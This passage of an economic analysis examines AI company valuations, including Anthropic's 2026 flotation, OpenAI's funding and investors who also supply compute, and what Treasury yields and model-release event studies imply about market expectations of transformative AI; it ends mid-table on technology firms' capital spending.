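
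The 48% figure depends on the newest investors having paid a fair price for their own shares. It also depends on how risky the companies were, because protection against a bad outcome is worth more when bad outcomes are more likely. The figure is an average across very different contracts, so cutting every AI company's valuation by a third would be wrong.

The right deduction for Anthropic's May 2026 round was probably small. Preferred shares normally turn into common shares in a flotation, which ends the right to repayment. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for its flotation within days of announcing the round, at the same $965 billion valuation. OpenAI's investors face a longer and less certain wait, so any protections they hold are worth more. The full terms of those shares are not public.

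### Investors who sell compute to the company

Some of the largest investors in Anthropic and OpenAI also supply their compute. Suppose a chipmaker pays 10 for 1% of an AI company, at a headline valuation of 1,000. The AI company spends the 10 on chips that it would otherwise have bought elsewhere. If half the price of a chip is profit, the chipmaker gets 5 back at once, so it breaks even if the AI company is really worth 500. In general:

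break-even value = headline valuation × (1 − *s* × *m*)

Here *s* is the extra spending that each dollar of investment brings the supplier, and *m* is the supplier's profit margin. If the AI company spent 20 instead of 10, the chipmaker would recover its investment even if its shares in the AI company were worthless.

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. A 17% profit margin on that contract would cover Microsoft's full $5 billion. Amazon's financing is tied to compute even more directly. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that Amazon had put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes and promised a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute.

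OpenAI has similar ties. It paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, mainly for compute, when its own revenue was $13.1 billion, according to Rolfes's *OpenAI* (2026). That payment was larger than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had promised to invest since 2019. In October 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and meets other targets.

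A supplier that already owns a large stake can also gain from a high price because it raises the value of that stake. Each $100 billion added to Anthropic's valuation adds almost $15 billion to the value of Amazon's holding. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of billions of dollars on its Anthropic preferred shares, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Such an investor loses little by overpaying for a few more shares, provided its accountants accept the new price as the value of the shares it already holds.

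Both arguments are weaker when compute is scarce. If Microsoft could have sold the same capacity to someone else at the same margin, its investment brought in no extra profit, and *s* is zero. Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, so its suppliers probably had other customers.

A funding round's price is also better evidence of a company's value when investors with nothing to sell to the company paid it. The investment firm ICONIQ led Anthropic's round in September 2025, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, led the next one with the investment firm Coatue. By contrast, Amazon and Nvidia provided 73% of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February 2026, and most of the rest came from SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in building data centres. That round's price is weaker evidence of OpenAI's value, although financial investors later joined at the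 same valuation.

Suppliers also invested when Anthropic floated. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers of $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the flotation, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). They paid $83 a share, the same price as the thousands of investors in the public offering.

### Anthropic's rise to $1.5 trillion

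Anthropic's valuation rose eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Valuation, $ billion | Run rate, $ billion | Multiple of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 183 | 5 | 37 |
| February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| November 2026, offering price | 1,500 | 68 | 22 |

The run rate grew nearly 14-fold over this period, and investors paid less for each dollar of it. They may have expected slower growth from a larger company.

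Part of each increase was also the new money raised. Anthropic received about $118 billion from the flotation and the private placement. Subtracting that from $1.5 trillion leaves about $1.38 trillion for the existing shares, 43% more than they were worth in May.

Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and large investors reportedly pressed for the lower end, according to Shao (2026) in *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side*. It first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then settled on $83. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion. The underwriters used their option to buy a further 147 million shares, which brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion.

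Trading began at $111.50 on 19 November. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to IANS's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut*, and the next day at $88.30. They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, about a third below the first trade, but recovered to close at $111.78 on 2 December. That was 35% above the offering price but barely above the first trade.

The latest price is less certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives $119.68 as the close on 3 December, but it was published three hours before trading ended, so the figure is better read as an early-afternoon price.

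### Why newspapers reported both $1.3 trillion and $2 trillion

Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cited a $2 trillion valuation on the first day of trading. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a figure more than a third lower. The share price fell only 13% between the opening and the close, so most of the difference comes from the number of shares counted.

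Issued shares are those somebody already owns. The fully diluted count adds shares that may be created later, mainly through employees' options and share awards. According to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, the November prospectus expected about 13.09 billion issued shares after the offering. Anthropic then enlarged the offering by about 300 million shares, so the final number is probably close to 13.4 billion. The reported valuations imply a fully diluted count of about 18.1 billion.

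| Price | | Issued shares, $ trillion | Fully diluted, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | Offering | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| $111.50 | First trade, 19 November | 1.49 | 2.02 |
| $97.17 | Close, 19 November | 1.30 | 1.76 |
| $88.30 | Close, 20 November | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| $111.78 | Close, 2 December | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| $119.68 | During trading, 3 December | 1.60 | 2.17 |

Euronews had multiplied the opening price by the larger count, and Bhuiyan the closing price by the smaller one.

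The larger count is better for judging how much Anthropic must earn, because future profits will be shared among all these owners. It is also the usual basis for private valuations, so May's $965 billion should be compared with $1.50 trillion rather than $1.11 trillion. But the larger count overstates the value somewhat, because staff who leave early lose some of their awards and people who use their options have to pay for the shares. If an employee can buy 100 shares at $20 when the market price is $80, the company receives $2,000, enough to buy back 25 shares, so the net increase is only 75.

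### One share in twelve

Only about one in twelve of Anthropic's issued shares was sold in the public offering. Most of the others were under a lock-up, meaning their owners had agreed not to sell for a time.

A small supply of shares can keep their price too high. Investors disagree about what a company is worth, and the most optimistic buy first. If there are few shares, the optimists can own all of them. Pessimists who own none can act on their view only by short-selling, which means borrowing shares to sell, and shares are hard to borrow when few are available.

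In an extreme case in March 2000, the technology company 3Com floated about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers. 3Com planned to give its own shareholders roughly 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $142, but 3Com closed at $81.81. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler calculated in 2003 that investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at about minus $22 billion, although it was a profitable business with plenty of cash. Palm was overpriced, and short-sellers could not borrow enough shares to bring the price down.

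Anthropic offered only a small proportion of its shares, but in dollars the offering was the largest ever. About 118 million shares, a tenth of those on sale, changed hands during part of 3 December alone. The shares also fell below the offering price within a week, so pessimists could evidently push the price down. A mispricing as large as Palm's is unlikely, but a smaller one would be hard to detect because there is no second price to compare, as there was with 3Com's.

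Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, reports that up to 303 million more Anthropic shares, equal to 27% of the offering, can be sold from 15 December, with more to follow in January. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that an oversupply could hold down the price over the next year.

Past releases of locked-up shares had modest effects. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups in US flotations from 1988 to 1997. When the lock-ups ended, trading volume rose permanently by about 40%, and the shares underperformed the market by about 1.5% over three days. Since everyone knew the dates in advance, prices should not have fallen at all. But Anthropic's shares often move by more than 1.5% in a day.

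Index funds may buy some of the new supply. These funds copy a list of shares and have to buy shares in any company that joins it, whatever the price. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that they could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. This presumably means 30% of the shares on sale, or about 340 million. That is slightly more than insiders can sell from 15 December.

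An index's rules determine how much of a newly listed company the funds that follow it must buy. Suppose these funds own 5% of every company in the index, and a newcomer is worth 1,500 but only 129 worth of its shares are on sale. The funds need 75 worth of shares, more than half of the supply, if the index counts all the newcomer's shares, but only about 6 if it counts just those on sale. Nasdaq is due to name the next members of its Nasdaq-100 index on 11 December, and Anthropic's inclusion was unconfirmed on 3 December.

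Index funds buy shares in companies that join an index, whatever those companies' prospects, but the effect of these purchases on prices has shrunk. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that shares in companies joining the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, gained an average of 7.4% in the 1990s and less than 1% in the 2010s. Traders now buy before the funds do. Few companies in their sample had only a small proportion of their shares on sale.

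### What buyers of new shares have earned

Underwriters usually set an offering price below what the market will pay. Since 1980, shares in US flotations have gained nearly 20% on average on their first day, according to data collected by Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida. Anthropic's 17% gain was ordinary by that measure, but it meant that the 1.127 billion shares were worth about $16 billion more at the first close than their buyers had paid.

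Returns after flotation have been poor. In 1991 Ritter published a study of 1,526 companies that floated between 1975 and 1984. Investors who bought at the first day's close earned 34% over three years, against 62% from similar companies already listed. He and Tim Loughran then examined flotations from 1970 to 1990 and found average returns of 5% a year over five years, compared with 12% for established companies of the same size.

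Alon Brav and Paul Gompers argued in 1997 that flotation itself did not cause the poor returns of newly floated shares. The worst returns came from small companies without venture-capital backing, and other small, highly priced companies that had not floated recently did just as badly. On this view, new shares disappoint for the same reason as other shares with high growth forecasts. Anthropic had venture-capital backing and is very large, so the average for all flotations is probably too pessimistic a guide, although its high price remains a concern.

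According to Shao, who cites Ritter's figures, only 14 of the 4,110 companies that floated from 1980 to 2024 were priced at more than 40 times their sales over the previous year, and those 14 returned less than the market on average. Anthropic's sales over the four quarters to September 2026 were about $35.3 billion. At $83 a share, its multiple is above that threshold on fully diluted shares, at about 43, but below it on issued shares, at about 31.

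Fourteen companies are too few to support firm conclusions. If three-year returns have a standard deviation of 100 percentage points across companies, the standard error of an average of 14 is about 27 points. A single success can also outweigh many failures. Facebook floated in 2012 at $38 a share, about 28 times its previous year's revenue, and lost more than half its value in under four months. The shares were back above $38 the following summer and later rose to many times that price.

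### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

The rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, floated in June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion. According to Rolfes, the shares rose from an offering price of $135 to a high of $225.64 within three trading days, then fell 35% to a low of $147.11 on 23 June. Anthropic's shares fell by almost the same percentage in its first days. By mid-July, SpaceX's share price was roughly where it had closed on the first day, and the company had joined the Nasdaq-100.

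Swings of a third in two such large companies suggest that first-week prices are a poor measure of value, because little can have changed in either business in so short a time. SpaceX is a weaker guide to an AI laboratory's value, because most of its revenue comes from launches and satellite internet. In July Rolfes put xAI's run rate at only $3.2 billion.

The Chinese developers Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax sell products more like Anthropic's. Both floated in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising less than $1 billion each. Zhipu's shares rose 13% on the first day and MiniMax's more than doubled. By late February both were trading at several times their offering prices and hundreds of times their 2025 revenue.

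These multiples are weak evidence that Anthropic was cheap, even though its own multiple was lower. Each company had sold less than a tenth of its shares, and some of the buyers had promised to hold theirs for six months. For most of 2026, the companies' shares were also among the very few that gave investors a stake in a business focused mainly on building AI models. Investors who would have preferred Anthropic could not buy its shares on a stock exchange until November.

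### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI filed confidentially for a flotation on 8 June 2026 and was considering a listing as early as September, with a target valuation of $1 trillion. Later that month, its advisers reportedly told it to either list in 2026 at a lower valuation or wait until 2027. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target. By November OpenAI planned to go public in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

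Rolfes reads the delay as evidence that public investors would have paid less than $1 trillion at the time. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had reasons to wait that did not depend on the price. A prospectus in late 2026 would have invited comparison between OpenAI's 2025 losses and Anthropic's first operating profit, and OpenAI had enough cash to postpone. Five months later, investors reportedly paid a price that valued the company at $1.25 trillion, although it then struggled to raise a further $20 billion.

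OpenAI's official valuation can go out of date because it changes only when the company agrees a new price with investors. On 4 December 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the quarter. Shares in SoftBank, one of its largest investors, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within the day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia fell 8.1% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%, while OpenAI's valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion.

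## What do bond yields reveal about expected AI progress?

The price of an AI company's shares depends on how far investors expect AI to advance and how much of the gain they expect that company to keep. A US government bond gives its owner no share of any AI company's profits, but its price should still change if investors come to expect transformative AI (AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival), because such AI would change how much people value future money. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied government bonds for this reason in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

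A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the government repays it. When the price rises, the yield falls. Part of the yield on an ordinary bond makes up for expected inflation. The US Treasury also sells inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is a real yield, the return above inflation.

### Why fast growth and extinction both raise real yields

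Economists' standard relation for the real interest rate on a safe loan is:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*² + *δ*

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Yearly real interest rate | Solved for |
| *ρ* | Impatience: how much less people value consumption for each year they wait | 1% |
| *γ* | Risk aversion: how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer | 2 |
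| *g* | Expected growth of log consumption, close to the percentage growth rate when growth is slow | 1% |
| *σ* | Uncertainty: the standard deviation of that growth | 2% |
| *δ* | Yearly risk of human extinction | 0 |

With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. People who expect to be much richer therefore want to save less or borrow, and the interest rate has to rise before anyone will lend to them. People who expect to die before the borrower repays them have little reason to save either. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more to guard against bad years.

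| Belief | *g* | *σ* | *δ* | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 2% | 0 | 2.9% |
| Very fast growth | 10% | 2% | 0 | 20.9% |
| Ordinary growth, high extinction risk | 1% | 2% | 10% | 12.9% |
| Very uncertain growth | 1% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |

High real yields could be a sign of great hope or great fear, because nobody would need the money from a bond either in a world where everyone already had all they wanted or after extinction.

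These rates are extreme because they assume investors are certain. Suppose instead that investors see only some chance that AI changes the world between ten and twenty years from now. In the next table, either growth jumps from 1% to 10% a year after year ten, or humanity dies out before year twenty. The yields are for a bond that makes a single payment in year twenty.

| Chance of the change | Yield if AI brings fast growth | Yield if AI brings extinction |
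|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 11.9% | The bond is worthless |

A 50% chance of fast growth raises the yield by less than a third as much as certainty of fast growth would, because the bond keeps its full value if nothing changes. Moderate yields are therefore compatible with a fair chance of transformative AI, but not with near-certainty.

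The level of yields is hard to interpret because nobody knows precisely how impatient or risk-averse people are. With ordinary growth and no AI, the relation gives a rate of 2.0% if risk aversion is 1 and 3.8% if it is 3. Changes in yields are more informative, as long as impatience and risk aversion stay the same.

### The argument from low interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using long-term real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. They considered both AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. Either prospect should raise real rates well before the event. They considered share prices a poorer guide because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

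Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning a few months later, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% and a one-year rate of 1.2%. The one-year rate is weak evidence, because it depends on growth over the next twelve months and could be low even if everyone expected transformative AI in ten years.

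The argument depends on growth raising interest rates, but several earlier studies found little or no such link. Chow and colleagues attributed this to the data those studies used. Over a year or two, the link can be reversed because high interest rates slow the economy. Many studies also estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which makes their figures for real rates inaccurate.

They therefore used two better measures. The first was the yield on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When these yields were higher, economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years also tended to be higher. The second combined ordinary bond yields with professional forecasters' long-term inflation forecasts from 89 countries over about 30 years, and gave similar results.

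The link is probably real, but it is less certain than one might expect from the number of countries in the sample. The British inflation-linked data run from 1985 to 2022, which is less than two full twenty-year periods. No country in the sample grew at anything like 30% a year, so any estimate of the effect at that rate comes from theory alone.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish updated the paper in June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the new version still finds that countries with higher expected and actual growth have higher medium-term real rates, and that extinction risk and expected growth affect rates in the same way. It also discusses exceptions. Rates might stay flat or fall if people are short-sighted, if they judge their standard of living against what they are used to, or if AI creates so many new products that even rich people still want more money.

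Low rates could also persist because people who expect transformative AI cannot easily move the market. If a few thousand of them stop saving, it makes no difference to world interest rates. Someone who expects extinction also gains nothing from a bet that pays out afterwards. But an investor could profit earlier if others changed their minds. If the yield on a single-payment twenty-year bond rose from 2.9% to 3.9%, its price would fall by about 18%, and anyone who had sold it short would collect the difference. Investors with large sums therefore have some reason to act on a well-founded belief, even if they can't be sure when others will share it.

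### Yields around thirty model releases

An event study compares prices around news dates with prices at other times. Andrews and Farboodi used one to see how US government bonds responded to AI news. An earlier version of their study covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

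Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a single-payment twenty-year bond by about 2%. Yields should have risen if investors had seen the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

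Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to tell good news from bad. More than 1,900 people had answered its question about when the first general AI system would appear, meaning one that can pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases for which the forecast moved earlier.

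Much of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release. News may have leaked, since outside testers sometimes get a model early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Leaks are less likely to explain a fall that begins two or three weeks ahead, so other causes may have contributed.

### How easily could chance produce this?

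Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi needed to know how often a fall this large would appear around dates that have nothing to do with AI. They answered this in two main ways:

- **Random dates.** They replaced the release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times.
- **Shifted yields.** They kept the release dates but moved the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

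Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant. Testing many maturities raises the chance of a false alarm, so the values below are corrected for that.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
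| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Forecast date moved closer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Forecast date moved closer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Forecast date moved further away | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Forecast date moved further away | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. Every trading day in 2025 lies within 30 trading days of some release, so the longer window leaves no ordinary days that year for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate overlapping windows, but it assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

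A third test checked whether yields fell most around the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast most. They did in the shorter window, with a corrected p-value of 0.003, but not in the longer one, where it was 0.441. The 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats each release as a separate case. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro one day after xAI released Grok 4.1, so the test counts nearly the same movements in yields and forecasts twice.

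The result also kept its direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three dates, including March 2023, just after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It held at long maturities when they allowed for economic news and stock-market volatility, and when they drew the random dates from days of Federal Reserve meetings or Treasury auctions. Yields also fell around the favourable releases when the sample was limited to 2025, a year the earlier version did not cover.

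PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* reports a similar pattern. The bond manager examined 43 release days since January 2023 and found that long-dated real and nominal yields tended to fall. Single days contain less unrelated news than windows of several weeks, but this evidence is only partly independent because many of the releases are probably the same.

### How large a change in beliefs?

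Andrews and Farboodi used the interest-rate relation to work out what investors would have to believe. They looked at forward yields, the rates implied today for loans that begin in the future. Rates for loans that begin ten years ahead should reflect AI's lasting effects better than rates for the next few years.

The average release lowered these forward yields by 0.098 percentage points. If the whole fall came from growth, then with a risk aversion of 2:

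change in expected growth = −0.098 ÷ 2 = −0.049 percentage points a year

If the whole fall in yields came from *δ*, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty), then *δ* fell by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty could also have lowered yields, but uncertainty about a lasting growth rate builds up over time and should lower the longest-term yields most. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern.

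They also showed that a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't explain everything. Extinction would make both an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond due on the same day worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio rose at maturities of nine years and more, though the rise at nine years was only marginally significant.

Across all 30 releases, the implied changes add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. The first would wipe out most of the growth Americans usually expect in consumption per person. The second would require the yearly chance to have been at least 2.93% in 2022, or about 26% over ten years. Investors would then have become much less worried, or less hopeful, during three years of rapid AI progress.

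Another difficulty is that yields did not rise around the 13 releases that moved the forecast date further away. Those releases may not have been bad news. In a separate Metaculus forecast, the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of these changes came in 2022 and 2023 because the probability has been above 95% ever since, so they explain little about the later releases.

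### Open-weight releases had the opposite effect

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many open-weight models, including those from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Its sample has 23 open and 24 closed releases, from late 2022 to August 2025. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

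If this is right, the total effect of AI releases on yields may be close to zero, and yields no longer imply implausibly large changes in beliefs. It also suggests that investors were responding to more than better technology, because open and closed models work in much the same way. They may care more about who will profit from AI. Open models can spread the gains more widely, and companies that want to run these models themselves may need to borrow to buy computers, which would push interest rates up.

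The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of Björkegren's tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. His conclusions also depend on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bonds, and with 47 releases in under three years, many of the windows around them overlap.

Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date closer and those that moved it further away, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When they added releases by Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for a total of 44 dates, yields still fell around favourable releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

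### Why might good AI news lower yields?

The simplest explanation for the fall in yields is that investors expect AI to slow consumption growth, perhaps because it replaces workers. Three other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth.

**Wealth shifts to the owners of risky assets.** Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled an economy in which AI automates most human work. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls close to zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

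The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds may become poorer. Suppose national consumption grows by 5% a year, but the consumption of bond buyers shrinks by 1% a year. With the illustrative values above, 5% growth gives an interest rate of 10.9%, while a 1% decline gives −1.1%. This explanation works only if something stops the newly rich from borrowing heavily from the bond buyers, because that borrowing would push the rate back up.

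Results of this kind are sensitive to assumptions. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*) assumed that a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. In this model, the prospect of transformative AI raised one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

**The rich save more.** In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI takes over work and shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. The long-run interest rate is:

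*R* = *ρ* ÷ (1 + *θW*)

Here *W* is the wealth of capital owners and *θ* measures how strongly they want to accumulate more. If *ρ* is 4% and *θW* rises from 0.5 to 1 because wealth doubles, the rate falls from 2.7% to 2%. But the rate first rises while companies compete for money to build data centres, and falls only once they have built enough to change the distribution of income.

**Faster growth makes government debt safer** because it raises tax revenue much more than government spending. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) measures the difference using official US budget estimates. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, tax revenue falls by $572 billion, but spending on programmes such as pensions and health care falls by only $43 billion.

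They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. Their article gives two estimates of the resulting fall in yields, 0.7 points and 1.01 points. Around the 17 releases in an earlier sample, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. At the lower estimate, investors would need to expect only about 0.01 points of extra growth per release to explain that fall. This is a much smaller change in beliefs than the growth reading requires. However, Congress could spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did after the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

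### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a further prediction that investors' behaviour can support or contradict.

| Explanation | What else should happen on good AI news | Evidence up to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Long-term growth forecasts fall | Needs forecasts from just before and after releases |
| Wealth shifts to owners of risky assets | Their assets gain value, and bond buyers expect to be poorer | No lasting rise in the S&P 500 or Nvidia shares |
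| The rich save more | Real yields rise at first and fall only in later years | Real yields fell most at short maturities |
| Government debt becomes safer | Insurance against US default gets cheaper | Little change in the price of five-year insurance |

None of the rival explanations fits the evidence well. The first two require somebody to get richer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting response in share prices. Investors might have expected the gains to go to companies that were still private, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody could observe those companies' prices daily.

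The saving explanation also has a timing problem. Around favourable releases, yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at the shortest maturities, but Caballero's model predicts that the investment boom would raise rates at those maturities.

The best evidence on the debt explanation is the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Prices of swaps on US government debt barely moved around the releases, apart from some changes early in the window. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between company and government yields should have widened. It narrowed slightly around favourable releases, though AI news may have made companies safer as well. Björkegren's result also counts against the debt explanation, because an open model that raises growth should bring in tax just as a closed one does.

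Better tests are possible. If the bond yields of governments with little debt fell just as much, safer US debt could not be the main cause. Surveys of households could show whether bond owners and shareholders expect AI to affect them differently. The easiest test is to repeat the study on 2026 releases, using the published windows and methods. If the effect disappears, chance was probably the best explanation.

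### Real yields in late 2026

Long-term real yields have risen a good deal since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called them low. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 and the ordinary ten-year yield was 5.07%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, calculates that the ordinary yield rose by 0.90 percentage points over the past year, all of it from the real yield. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found in September that most of the rise since February also came from the real yield.

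Expectations of transformative AI should push yields in this direction. As recently as March, Halperin was discussing why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

AI is not the only possible explanation for the rise in Treasury yields, however. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports housing economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three models in which higher expected short-term interest rates account for much of the 2026 rise. Investors may expect higher rates because they foresee faster growth, or because they think the Federal Reserve will have to fight inflation.

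Borrowing by AI companies may also have raised yields. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), technology companies had borrowed $250 billion in bond markets by early June, and analysts thought AI investment was partly behind a jump in 30-year yields to their highest since 2007. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (2026), De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls expect data centres to need large and persistent financing, which would add to the long-term debt that investors must absorb.

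MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more sceptical. The effect is strongest when investors treat AI companies' bonds as substitutes for government bonds, but the extra yield on many AI companies' bonds has been rising since autumn 2025, which makes them less like government bonds. The $250 billion is also less than 1% of the roughly $32 trillion of US government debt. A company that borrows to build a data centre only has to expect to make a profit itself, so its borrowing is not evidence that bond investors expect the whole economy to grow faster.

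The present yield limits how strongly bond investors can expect their money to be worthless to them by 2036, whether through extinction or unlimited plenty. At a real yield of 2.91%, a payment of 100 due in ten years costs about 75 today. If investors would otherwise have paid the full 100, the discount of 25 would correspond to a 25% chance of that outcome. Impatience and ordinary growth normally account for much of the discount, so the implied chance is probably well below 25%. If nothing else changed, the past year's rise in the yield alone corresponds to an increase of about 8 percentage points in that chance.

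Higher real yields also reduce what AI companies are worth. For the hypothetical company whose free cash flow reaches 100 in year ten, raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.9% cuts the present value of its cash flows after year ten from 492 to about 407. An AI company therefore needs larger profits to justify the same price, even if yields rose because investors expect more from AI.

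## What do share prices and investment reveal about expected AI progress?

Share prices should respond to expected AI progress more directly than government bonds do, because shareholders own a claim on the profits. But investors may pay a high price for a share because they expect large profits, accept a low return, want the share as insurance, or are wrong.

If a share costs 50 and will pay a dividend of 1 next year, the constant-growth formula for terminal values implies that investors require a return two percentage points above the growth rate of dividends. Very different beliefs about dividend growth are consistent with that price, depending on the return investors require.

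| Why investors pay 50 | Return they require | Dividend growth they expect |
|---|---|---|
| They expect high profits | 8% | 6% |
| They accept a low return on all shares | 5% | 3% |
| They accept a low return on this share because it pays out in bad times | 5% | 3% |
| They are wrong, and dividends will grow by only 3% | 8% | 6% |

In the last case the share is worth only 20. Since the price is the same in every row, economists have looked for other evidence, including how much technology companies invest.

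### From capital spending to a productivity boom

Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most AI data centres.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
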